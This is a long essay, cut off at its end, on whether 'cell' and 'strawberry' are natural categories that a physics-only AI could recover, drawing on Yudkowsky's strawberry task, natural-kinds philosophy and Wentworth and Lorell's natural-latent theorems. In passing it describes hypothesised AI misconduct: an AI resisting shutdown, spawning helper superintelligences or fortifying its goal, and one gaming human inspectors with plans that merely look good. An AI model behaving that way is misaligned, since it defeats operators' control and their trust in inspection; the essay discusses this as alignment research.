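# Would an accurate physical model contain the categories "cell" and "strawberry"?

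## The strawberry task and what it means for a category to be natural

The strawberry task is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their builders intend. An AI is told to put two strawberries on a plate, identical to each other cell for cell, and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, devised the task. It was meant to raise no deep moral questions but still involve most of the difficulty of controlling a very capable AI.

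The order also contains two ordinary words, "strawberry" and "cellular", and an AI can carry it out only if something in its picture of the world corresponds to them. This is hardly a problem for an AI that learned from human writing, because people often write about strawberries and cells. But some researchers would like to build AI that knows physics and engineering and nothing about people. Such an AI could find the two categories unaided if any accurate account of the physical world would contain them. If their boundaries depend on human interests, though, it may be unable to find them, and so unable to represent the task.

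### Wording and purpose

In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky described the task to Harris as "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." Later in the conversation, he added that the strawberries should be on a plate and that the universe should survive the attempt. His colleague Nate Soares gives a fuller version in *A central AI alignment problem*, in which the AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical "down to the cellular but not molecular level", and then do nothing else.

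Soares links each part of this wording to something an observer would learn if the AI succeeded. Copying a strawberry at the level of cells takes a capable AI, since nobody today knows how to do it. If the AI then produces strawberries rather than something else it prefers, its builders have shown that they can direct it. If it stops afterwards, it is probably corrigible, meaning roughly that it keeps its side effects small and lets its operators shut it down. Soares allows that it might instead stop because it has a very good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing. He calls that notion delicate and human, so a part of the task that sounds purely physical may also depend on human concepts.

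Yudkowsky wanted a task hard enough that the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, yet clearly possible under the laws of physics, which is presumably why he didn't require the strawberries to match at the molecular level. He also wanted a task that clearly didn't pose a moral dilemma like the trolley problem. He worried that, while making the strawberries, a powerful system might build further superintelligences to help, prevent anyone from switching it off, or put up giant fortresses around the strawberries to push the probability of success as near to 1 as possible. He told Harris that getting two strawberries without any of this was already 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%.

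Both men chose the example to ask about control, and they took the meaning of "strawberry" for granted. They were not asking whether a machine could discover the category for itself. But a task with no moral content can still have human content, and this matters a good deal for an AI with no knowledge of people.

### An AI with no model of people

Here, a "human-blind" AI is one whose builders have restricted it to physical science and engineering, so that it has no model of people, their language or their purposes. The best-known argument for working in this direction is Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" mainly for anything an AI learns from expressions of human values, such as what people say they want, how they behave and what they approve of. Most proposals for safe AI rely on such models, and Kumar and Garrabrant think the field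 should also develop approaches that don't.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human inspection of an AI's work is less informative when the AI has learned what the inspectors approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city and human experts inspect the plans. A plan that looks good to the experts is decent evidence of a good plan if the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about them. But if the AI has also learned what experts approve of, it may have found a plan that merely looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exam papers. The student's score rises but becomes a less and less reliable measure of whether the student knows the subject.

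They have other reasons too. A programming error does more harm in a system that holds detailed information about human preferences. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of the goal, a machine built to solve abstract puzzles does much less harm than one built to promote human welfare. A system that knows how people make mistakes also has most of what it needs to manipulate them. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

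A more specific proposal is called STEM AI. Its builders would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to make sure that it models nothing else. Such a system could in principle work on protein folding or nanotechnology. It could not help to align later AI systems, because its safety would depend on never modeling humans. Copying a strawberry looks like a suitable task for it, since this is a hard biotechnology problem that involves no people.

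The strawberry task may not be human-independent. Kumar and Garrabrant say the main difficulty with their proposal is that somebody has to turn useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks" before a system without human models can take them on. They also note that even tasks that seem independent reveal something about the people who set them. A transit system is designed for human passengers, for example, and a set of puzzles reveals something about its designer. If physics settles what a cell and a strawberry are, the task is human-independent. If it does not, whoever gives the order has to supply the rest of the definition, and the system learns a little about people. That need not defeat the proposal, since a few facts about how people classify fruit are far from a psychological model that would help an AI deceive its operators. But the task would still contain some human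 information, and we would want to know how much.

### Is it in the world, is it in the model, can anyone point to it?

A word like "strawberry" raises three questions that are easy to confuse, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether the category exists in the world, so that strawberries differ from other things in ways that do not depend on who is looking. The second is whether an accurate model represents the category, so that some part of the model tracks strawberries. The third is whether anyone can get an AI to pursue strawberries and not something that only resembles them.

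A model that computes the path of every particle on a kitchen table would correctly predict what happens to a strawberry there, yet it need not contain any single quantity that stands for the strawberry. The category could be real and still not appear in the model in a usable form. Researchers have treated recovering such hidden structure as a technical problem in its own right. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* is an attempt to locate a moving pattern inside a very simple simulated world. Its stated aim is an approach that should work equally well for finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory.

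Even if the model represents strawberries, the operator still has to get the AI to aim at that part of the model. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, an article from an online collection of explanations of alignment problems, discusses how to tell an AI "give me a strawberry" and not get a plastic or poisonous one. Showing real strawberries to the AI's camera, the obvious method, leaves the goal ambiguous because the AI receives only images, and "whatever makes the camera produce this image" fits the examples as well as "strawberry" does. A plastic fruit or a photograph would satisfy that wrong interpretation.

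The Arbital article sets aside philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. It assumes that people have a good enough sense of the clear cases, at least while nobody is trying to fool them. That assumption seems right for handing somebody a strawberry, but it is less safe for an AI that invents its own biotechnology, since such an AI can make kinds of objects that nobody has had to classify before. In the discussion beneath the article, one reader added that it will be hard even to separate these problems until somebody specifies what a goal and a concept are inside an actual system. Separating them is still worthwhile, because physics and biology provide evidence about whether the category is in the world, while experiments on trained systems provide evidence about what models represent.

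Pointing can also succeed when the category is a human invention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100" as an example of an artificial grouping. We wouldn't expect a physics textbook to include this category, but someone with a price list could easily teach it to a computer.

Some alignment researchers hope that most everyday categories are natural. Their view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, consists of three claims. The first is that the world allows compact summaries, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second is that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries match the concepts people use every day. A tank of gas illustrates the first claim. It holds an astronomical number of molecules,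 yet temperature, volume and the amount of gas are enough to predict how hard the gas will push on a piston.

The claim about convergence covers the internal workings of minds as well as their predictions. This makes it a stronger claim, since two systems could make identical predictions through quite different internal processes. Its supporters expect it to hold for minds that have limited computing power and that came from something like evolution or machine learning, but not for every conceivable intelligence. The limit on computing power matters because a mind that could track every particle would not need summaries.

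For a human-blind AI, the hypothesis depends mostly on the claim that the summaries match human concepts. Such an AI might describe plant tissues compactly and very well, yet divide them into categories that don't include "strawberry". The hypothesis also concerns only what a mind knows, not what it will try to do. Soares emphasizes this gap, arguing that many kinds of training push an AI toward accurate thinking, but no comparable pressure pushes it toward the goals people would like it to have.

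### Three accounts of natural kinds

Philosophers have long asked whether categories exist in the world, and they call those that do "natural kinds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a grouping that follows the structure of nature rather than what people want or do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly weaker definition that is more useful here: the grouping must reflect something about the world and not only the interests of those who classify. People surely noticed strawberries because they like eating them, but under the weaker definition strawberries can still be a natural kind if they also belong together for some other reason. Pieces of zinc belong together in this way. "Culinary vegetables", one of the Stanford encyclopedia's own examples, don't qualify because the grouping, though far from arbitrary,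 exists because of cooks.

Philosophers disagree about what the other reason has to be. On one account, it is a hidden essence, an underlying structure that makes a thing what it is and explains the properties people can see. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view popular again in the 1970s with arguments about how words like "gold" and "water" work. Kripke argued that a metal that looked like gold but did not have atomic number 79 would not be gold. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that when people on Earth say "water", they do not refer to that liquid.

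Chemical elements fit the account very well. All gold atoms, and only gold atoms, have 79 protons, and the structure of the atom explains the metal's colour and malleability. The boundaries between elements are also sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that chlorine has 17 protons and argon 18, and no nucleus can have a number in between. To show that "cell" or "strawberry" is natural in this sense, one would have to find an internal property that all members and only members have, show that it explains their other properties, and check that no smooth series of intermediate cases leads out of the category.

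Even in chemistry this is harder than the example of gold suggests. Water contains H2O molecules but also ions that constantly form and break up, and the interactions among them produce the behaviour that people associate with water. In biology the account mostly fails. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) argue in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* that this is because members of biological kinds vary by nature. Electrons are all alike, but tigers differ from one another and natural selection works on those differences, so a biologist who ignored them as noise would lose part of the explanation.

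Wilson and his co-authors prefer an account that Richard Boyd first proposed in the 1980s. For Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Members of a species interbreed, inherit from common ancestors and face similar conditions, so most of them share most of the typical traits. No single trait is required, and the kind can have vague boundaries. Elements also count as natural kinds on this account, because the laws of physics hold their properties together so strictly that every member has all of them. The account also suits many biological categories smaller than a species, and Wilson and his co-authors include a type of cell among their examples.

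To apply Boyd's account to strawberries, one would measure whether their properties occur together more reliably than chance, and then look for the cause. The account has two known weak points. Nobody has said how many shared properties are enough, and Carl Craver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, doubts that one can say where a mechanism ends, or when two mechanisms are of the same type, without relying partly on convention. If he is right, human choices still partly determine which categories count as natural. Matthew Slater responds to the difficulties over mechanisms by dropping the requirement for one and asking only that the cluster be stable enough to support good inferences.

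John Dupré's account is the most generous. He holds that things resemble one another in countless ways, that different purposes make different resemblances important, and that all the resulting classifications can be equally natural. He calls this position promiscuous realism. It counts as realism because the members of a category must share real features, and being grouped together by somebody is not enough. Many of his examples are plants, but the point also holds for atoms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a scientist interested in radioactive decay could group tritium, a form of hydrogen, with carbon-14 because both are unstable. This classification is legitimate even though it groups different elements together.

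So a follower of Dupré would check that strawberries share some objective feature, and then ask what purpose makes that feature worth attention. "Strawberry" would very likely count as natural by this test, but that would hardly help a human-blind AI with the strawberry task. An enormous number of other groupings would also count as natural, and the AI would have no reason to pick the one people have in mind.

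The elements survive this problem because a model built to forecast decay has to track the number of protons, whatever its builders cared about at first. A nucleus of neptunium-239, for example, decays by turning one of its neutrons into a proton, which makes it a nucleus of plutonium. The decay scientist's other way of sorting atoms adds to the periodic table but does not replace it. Slater has suggested that some clusters may likewise be useful to a discipline "no matter how a discipline adjusted its norms and aims". Critics can reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a similar context, that people judge the success of their classifications by their own aims. Still, agreement among investigators with very different aims would be hard to explain if their classifications depended only on those aims. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement across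 different minds.

### Things people make and lines people draw

The fact that growers bred the strawberries sold in shops does not show that "strawberry" is a human category, because the history of a thing is separate from the boundary of a category. Vitamin C synthesised in a laboratory is the same compound that an orange contains. Although rutherfordium is an artificial element, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a good candidate for a natural kind. On the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, naturalness belongs to the grouping and not to the things in it, so a natural kind can have artificial members. Kinds with no members outside the laboratory are more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their status open to debate, and rates bismuth germanate, a wholly synthetic compound used in particle detectors, as a less obvious natural kind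 than rutherfordium.

Something can depend on people causally or by definition. Rutherfordium depends on people causally, because without physicists there would be none on Earth. Money depends on people by definition, because a printed slip is money only as long as people treat it as money. We can tell the two apart by imagining that the people change while the object stays the same. If everyone vanished tonight, an atom of rutherfordium would still have 104 protons until it decayed, but a banknote would just be printed paper. Similarly, a $95 shoe leaves the category "footwear under $100" when the shopkeeper raises its price to $100, even though the shoe itself stays the same.

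Many categories will be mixed. For example, breeders helped shape the cells in a strawberry. This causal dependence is no obstacle for a human-blind AI with a strawberry in front of it. The AI would have trouble only if the boundary of "strawberry" or "cell" changed when human purposes changed.

### Measuring information in bits

Much of the technical work on these questions uses two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

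H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin under a cup is heads or tails with probability 1/2 each, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit.

Suppose Anna looks under the cup and reports what she saw, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Anyone who hears her say "heads" should now put 90% on heads and 10% on tails, and the formula gives about 0.47 bits for the uncertainty that is left. Her report has removed the other 0.53 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between the coin and the report:

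I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. When Kumar and Garrabrant worry about an AI whose outputs have high mutual information with human judgement, they are using the idea informally, for an AI whose outputs depend too much on what its inspectors think.

If Ben also looks at the coin, with the same error rate and without talking to Anna, their reports agree 82% of the time and have about 0.32 bits of mutual information. All of this information is due to the coin, so someone who already knows how it landed learns nothing about Ben's report from Anna's. A property cluster of Boyd's type has a similar structure. The colour, smell and surface of a fruit carry information about one another, and a common cause may explain why. Natural latents, a recent proposal for identifying categories that different minds should share, are based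 on a precise version of this idea.

The same arithmetic can measure how much a category depends on people. The measure is the uncertainty that remains about whether an object belongs to the category once we have the object's full physical description. For a lump of gold, this is zero bits, because the description includes the number of protons in each atom. For "footwear under $100", some uncertainty remains however detailed the description is, because a shoe's physical properties don't determine its price.

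## Choosing a test: which summaries every accurate model must determine

A category can be fully determined by physics and still be useless to a human-blind AI. An object's full physical description determines whether it contains an odd number of atoms, so the category "things with an odd number of atoms" leaves zero bits of uncertainty, just as gold does. But nobody uses that category to predict anything. The strawberry task needs a stricter test that picks out the groupings an accurate model can hardly do without.

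Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove two theorems that supply such a test. They start from the problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that an AI could predict everything people predict without sharing their concepts. Yet babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have narrowed down what it might mean before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell ask what a concept must be like for its owner to be certain that anyone who makes the same predictions can work it out from their own concepts.

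### Two agents and two parts of the world

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Each has a model of the same environment. Each model covers at least two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or one object at two times. Each also contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Alice's latent and Bob's may have nothing obvious in common. We know only that the two agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.

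A latent Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Early rolls of a loaded die, for example, help to predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the loading learns nothing more about later rolls from the early ones. In practice mediation is rarely exact. With two parts, the error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits the parts still share after we know Λ.

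A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both zero, or small in the approximate case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share the lighting.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If two people own copies of the same novel and have scribbled in the margins, we can get the printed text from either copy, and once we know the text, we can learn nothing about one owner's scribbles from the other's. The text is therefore a natural latent over the two copies. Wentworth and Lorell show that every exact case has this form. Some feature of one part always equals some feature of the other, and the two parts are otherwise independent.

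The coin that Anna and Ben looked at under a cup satisfies only one of the conditions. It mediates perfectly between their reports, but either report alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If each of them looked a hundred times, with an independent 10% chance of error each time, either set of reports would almost certainly show which side was up, and the coin would be a natural latent to a very good approximation. So whether something is a natural latent depends on how much of the world we count as one part.

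### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem concerns two latents that may belong to different models. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose we know Λ but are still unsure about Λ′. Looking at X₁ would remove the doubt, because X₁ alone determines Λ′. It would also give us new information about X₂, because X₂ has to agree with the same value of Λ′. But Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so once we know Λ, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. This is a contradiction, so Λ must determine Λ′.

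The same argument works when the conditions hold only roughly. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem using mutual information, and in that language a proof takes a few lines. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into two pieces:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ).

The last term is at most ε₁, the error in reading Λ′ off X₁. The term before it measures what X₁ adds about Λ′ once we know Λ. It can't exceed the mediation error plus ε₂, the error in reading Λ′ off X₂, because X₂ almost fixes Λ′ and X₁ says almost nothing more about X₂. Altogether,

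H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

Small errors in the conditions therefore produce only a small error in the conclusion.

Alice's natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, and in this sense it is the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines everything that is redundant over the two parts. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so both carry the same information even if Alice and Bob name it differently.

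### Why only natural latents come with a guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's other theorem shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose Alice's latent mediates. Then Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction follows from the first theorem. The other follows because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. X₁ always mediates, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂, and the same is true of X₂ with the roles swapped. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent must also mediate, because otherwise she could pick a constant such as the number 7, which any latent determines but which carries no information about X₁ or X₂.

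To test "cell" and "strawberry", we choose two or more parts of the world, propose a variable such as "this is a strawberry", and calculate its mediation and redundancy errors. If both are small, any model that predicts those parts correctly and accounts for the connection between them contains enough information to determine the category, whoever built the model and whatever it was for. If the redundancy error is large, some accurate model may lack the category. If only the mediation error is large, every such model still determines the category, but the category leaves much of the connection between the parts unexplained, as the number 7 does.

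### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med = 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch nearly always has the same median, unless the coin is close to fair.

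The remaining uncertainty about which side won the first batch depends on how many heads came up in the second. If there were 600, we can be practically certain that heads also won the first batch. If there were 520, there is roughly an 18% chance that tails won, which leaves about 0.7 bits of uncertainty. If there were 500, a full bit remains. Since Carol began with a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and averaging the uncertainty over all of them gives 0.058 bits.

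A rough check gives nearly the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty is about 1 bit inside the band and about zero outside it, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about Carol's first median. Wentworth and Lorell use the same redundancy error for both batches and get a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is fairly close in this case.

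### Gases, and processes with slow and fast parts

The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The parts are chunks of gas, each far larger than a molecule and not too close to the others. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one chunk, so the temperature is redundant. Molecular collisions scramble everything else, and once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the exact state of one chunk from the exact state of another. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the temperature, or something equivalent to it, to be a natural latent over the chunks.

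Soares explains the appeal of such cases with the example of a single molecule. Suppose we know the starting state of a box of gas imperfectly and want to predict the velocity of molecule number 57 a long time later. Our best prediction is a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy per molecule. A much more intelligent predictor can't do better unless it knows the starting state precisely enough to simulate the whole box. So even a superintelligence would have to use energy in its calculations in some form.

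Strawberries and cells are not gases in equilibrium, so a more relevant example for them is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Over a given period, some chains have a slow part that almost certainly stays the same and a fast part that the process thoroughly scrambles. In such a chain, Wentworth and Lorell expect the slow part to be a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. It is redundant because it can be read from either state, and it mediates because nothing else about the earlier state survives.

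A molecule bounces around inside two rooms joined by a pinhole. In an hour it visits every corner of its room many times but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing through the hole. Knowing which room it is in now helps a great deal in predicting where it will be in an hour, but knowing its position within that room doesn't help. Its present state determines its present room exactly, and its state an hour later leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about that room. Any model that explains how the two states are connected must therefore determine the present room to within about a hundredth of a bit, even if the modeller has no concept of a room.

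"Which room" is a coarse-graining, meaning that it treats many detailed states as one. Here the dynamics, rather than human interests, justify the choice of which differences to ignore. But the result depends on the interval. After a thousandth of a second the molecule has barely moved, so its starting position still helps predict where it is, and a model that kept only the room would lose most of that information. After a century it has passed through the hole so often that even its starting room no longer helps. A category can therefore be natural over an hour but not over a century, and someone has to decide which interval matters.

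### What the agents have to agree on

The theorems require Alice and Bob to agree only on the probabilities of the parts in question. Independence has to hold only within each agent's own model, so neither needs to know the true probabilities. A botanist and a human-blind AI could meet these conditions for two halves of a fruit while holding very different views about farming.

They must also divide the world into the same parts. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out that the definitions in Wentworth's earlier work depend on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one division because influences travel locally. It would be strange, for instance, to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One of the critics answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's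 distance from it, which seems reasonable but isn't local in this sense. Neither side has a theorem, but for ordinary solid objects Wentworth's answer seems to me a good enough starting point, since sensors and physical processes both deal with neighbouring regions. It still leaves open how big the parts should be.

The size of the pieces matters a lot when we apply the test to living things. We can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant over atoms. Wentworth accepts this and says that redundancy over every tiny part is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that we can recognise the dog with one atom missing is too weak, because we could still recognise it with a great many missing. He would like a condition about random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms, but the obvious version fails. In some systems, any 2% of the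 variables reveal a fact even though no single variable carries any information about it. Until somebody finds the right condition, anyone who applies the test to a fruit has to choose the pieces and defend the choice.

Finally, Bob's latent must account for all of the dependence between the parts. The guarantee weakens by the number of bits of dependence it leaves unexplained. An AI whose model of a fruit contains only its colour leaves most of the dependence between the fruit's two halves unexplained, so the theorems don't imply that it has any notion of a strawberry.

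### Determined does not mean represented

A model that lists the position and velocity of every particle, called the full microstate, satisfies the theorems trivially. It mediates between the parts because it includes them, so it determines every natural latent. But it also determines whether the number of atoms is odd. Natural latents differ from that fact because mediators containing less information also determine them, including the smallest possible mediator, which leaves out everything the parts don't share.

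"Determines" is also weaker here than it sounds. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, one variable approximately determines another if little entropy remains in the second once we know the first. This may or may not mean that some function computes the second from the first with high probability, and it doesn't mean that anyone can evaluate such a function quickly. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Wentworth and Lorell prove nothing about how much computation is needed. So a particle-by-particle model of the kitchen table could determine where the strawberry is without giving us a practical way to find it.

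They do give reasons to expect that real systems often represent natural latents explicitly. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, but can pass along only limited information, benefits from passing the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when any one of its inputs fails benefits from tracking what all the inputs share. Both arguments are plausible intuitions about optimised systems, separate from the theorems.

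Even if a category passes the test, different models may encode it differently. Two natural latents over the same parts are equivalent only in the information they carry, so one model could store temperature as a single number and another could spread it across thousands of internal values. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth's results didn't address how minds encode their abstractions. Wentworth agreed completely and said that this had become his main topic of work. For a human-blind AI, then, passing the test would make a category recoverable from physics in principle, meaning that one could compute it from an accurate physical model without human labels, but one would still have to find it inside a particular system.

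### Stochastic latents and the proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of redundancy. In the strict, deterministic version, each part fixes the latent. In the looser, stochastic version, each part only has to give as much information about the latent as both parts together do, even if that leaves us uncertain. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs up and your skin gets goosebumps at about the same temperature. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, though you still don't know the exact temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. "Cold enough for goosebumps" is a deterministic one, because you can determine it from either the mirror or your skin.

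The deterministic version gives the cleaner guarantee, but the stochastic version is easier to check in data, so it would be convenient if a stochastic natural latent always came with a deterministic one of similar quality. This is true in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof for the approximate case in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They withdrew it after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. *Natural Latents* uses only the deterministic version, so the two theorems above never depended on the failed proof.

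Lorell settled the question in August 2026 with a new proof, produced with the help of language models and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof shows that for any two finite observables, if some stochastic latent has small errors, then some deterministic latent has errors that add up to at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic errors. That multiple was 1,771 at first, compared with 9 in the failed proof, and other contributors soon reduced it to 96. It can't be lower than about 1.95, and Lorell's experiments suggest that the smallest multiple that works is around 2.

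With a multiple of 96, if the stochastic errors total 0.001 bits, a deterministic latent is guaranteed to exist with errors of at most about 0.1 bits. But if they total 0.02 bits, the limit rises to 1.9 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no category. So for now it is safer to test "cell" and "strawberry" directly against the deterministic conditions.

### How much noise costs

Real observations are noisy, and even 1% noise rules out exact natural latents almost everywhere, so nearly every concept would fail a test that required them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit and a perfect copy of it, which share 1 bit that can be determined from either one. If the copy is replaced by a random bit 1% of the time, the two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each of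 them alone.

The useful question is how small the errors can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two parts. Call what the second part still adds about the latent, once we know the first, the remainder. Then

remainder₁ + remainder₂ = [I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂)] + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The bracket is the information in the latent beyond what the two parts share, and the final term is the mediation error. A latent can have a large remainder because it contains too much detail or explains too little. Anna's and Ben's single looks at the coin show the first problem. The two reports together carry 0.74 bits about the coin but share only 0.32, so the remainders add up to 0.42 bits, or 0.21 each.

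For two noisy measurements that follow a joint bell curve, the same work finds the best possible trade-off. If the latent must explain everything the measurements share, each remainder is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, where ρ is the correlation between the measurements. Surprisingly, this minimum rises as the measurements become more alike, approaching half a bit just before they coincide. If we allow some unexplained agreement, we can reduce the larger error to about a fifth of a bit at high correlations, but no further. The half bit also appears when two people each roll the same loaded die many times. However much data each has, combining it halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information.

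*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* correctly concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, but losing half a bit matters little when the concept carries many bits. Carol's 1,000 flips, for example, supply more than 4 bits about the bias. Categories with a few distinct values can lose much less than continuous quantities if each part contains many traces of them, as when Anna and Ben look at the coin a hundred times. Noise therefore threatens a category like "ripe", which comes in degrees, more than one like "has a nucleus".

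### When the predictions differ slightly

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the parts in question. Wentworth and Lorell themselves published a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), showing that nearly identical predictions do not always lead to nearly identical latents.

Suppose someone sends a million random bits through a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two predictions are. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects no correlation between input and output.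 Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest several repairs. One could measure closeness differently, since the two sets of predictions are intuitively not close. One could also assume a single true distribution that both agents try to learn, or accept only latents that survive an update from one view to the other. They later proved a bound for one way of constructing latents, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* adds the partial result that if a latent stays natural in a blend of several models however we change the weights, it is natural in each model separately.

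Some readers doubted that anything needed repair, because a little evidence should sometimes change concepts, as when a short scientific paper rightly changes how its readers think about the brain. I find this persuasive for familiar objects. If Bob saw just a hundred output bits match the input, he would become nearly certain that the channel worked, which would end the disagreement. People and AI systems have far more evidence than that about ordinary strawberries. The counterexample is more worrying for objects that nobody has seen yet, such as the products of a novel biotechnology, because the two sides would have only their prior opinions to go on.

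### Do the theorems explain anything about everyday objects?

Soares shares Wentworth's hope for a theory of this kind but was unimpressed by the mathematics when he reviewed it. His main complaint was about an earlier theorem that worked only for infinitely many variables. He said the world has only finitely many windows, so he learned nothing from the theorem about the concept "window". Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same criticism, and Wentworth accepted it, later adding that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The objection doesn't apply to the 2025 theorems, which need only two observables and have explicit error bounds, as Carol's coin shows.

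Soares's other objection still stands: Wentworth's argument assumed that short summaries exist, when the interesting question was why and under what conditions the world allows them. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap. The newer theorems don't fill it, since they describe what follows if a natural latent exists, and many pairs of variables have none. Wentworth also admitted to Chan, Lang and Jenner that he had overclaimed by treating the constraints between distant parts as necessarily low-dimensional. Whether cells and strawberries are natural latents is therefore a question for biology that further proofs alone can't settle.

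Soares also worried about circularity. If we define "window" by what we can infer about one window from all the others, we seem to need the concept before we can collect the examples. Wentworth, replying to someone with the same worry about dogs, said that this problem comes up routinely in clustering. One equation assigns objects to clusters given a description of each cluster, another describes the clusters given their members, and together they usually have only a few solutions. I think this answers the worry, but someone still has to choose which properties to measure.

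Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a very large number of natural abstractions. The ones a particular mind used would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

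## Checking whether the answer changes with the observer's sensors, goals and memory

If Soares is right, a category could pass the test for one kind of mind and fail it for another. A human-blind AI might have sensors, goals and a memory very unlike ours, so we need to know how much each can change the result. Even temperature and pressure, the best examples of summaries determined by the physical world, depend a little on the observer.

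### Pressure, or the position of one molecule

Martín Soto raised the problem in a February 2024 conversation with Wentworth, which is listed on the *Natural Abstraction* page of the online forum LessWrong. Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because people are large patterns of matter that care about other large patterns. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one gas molecule would have no use for it.

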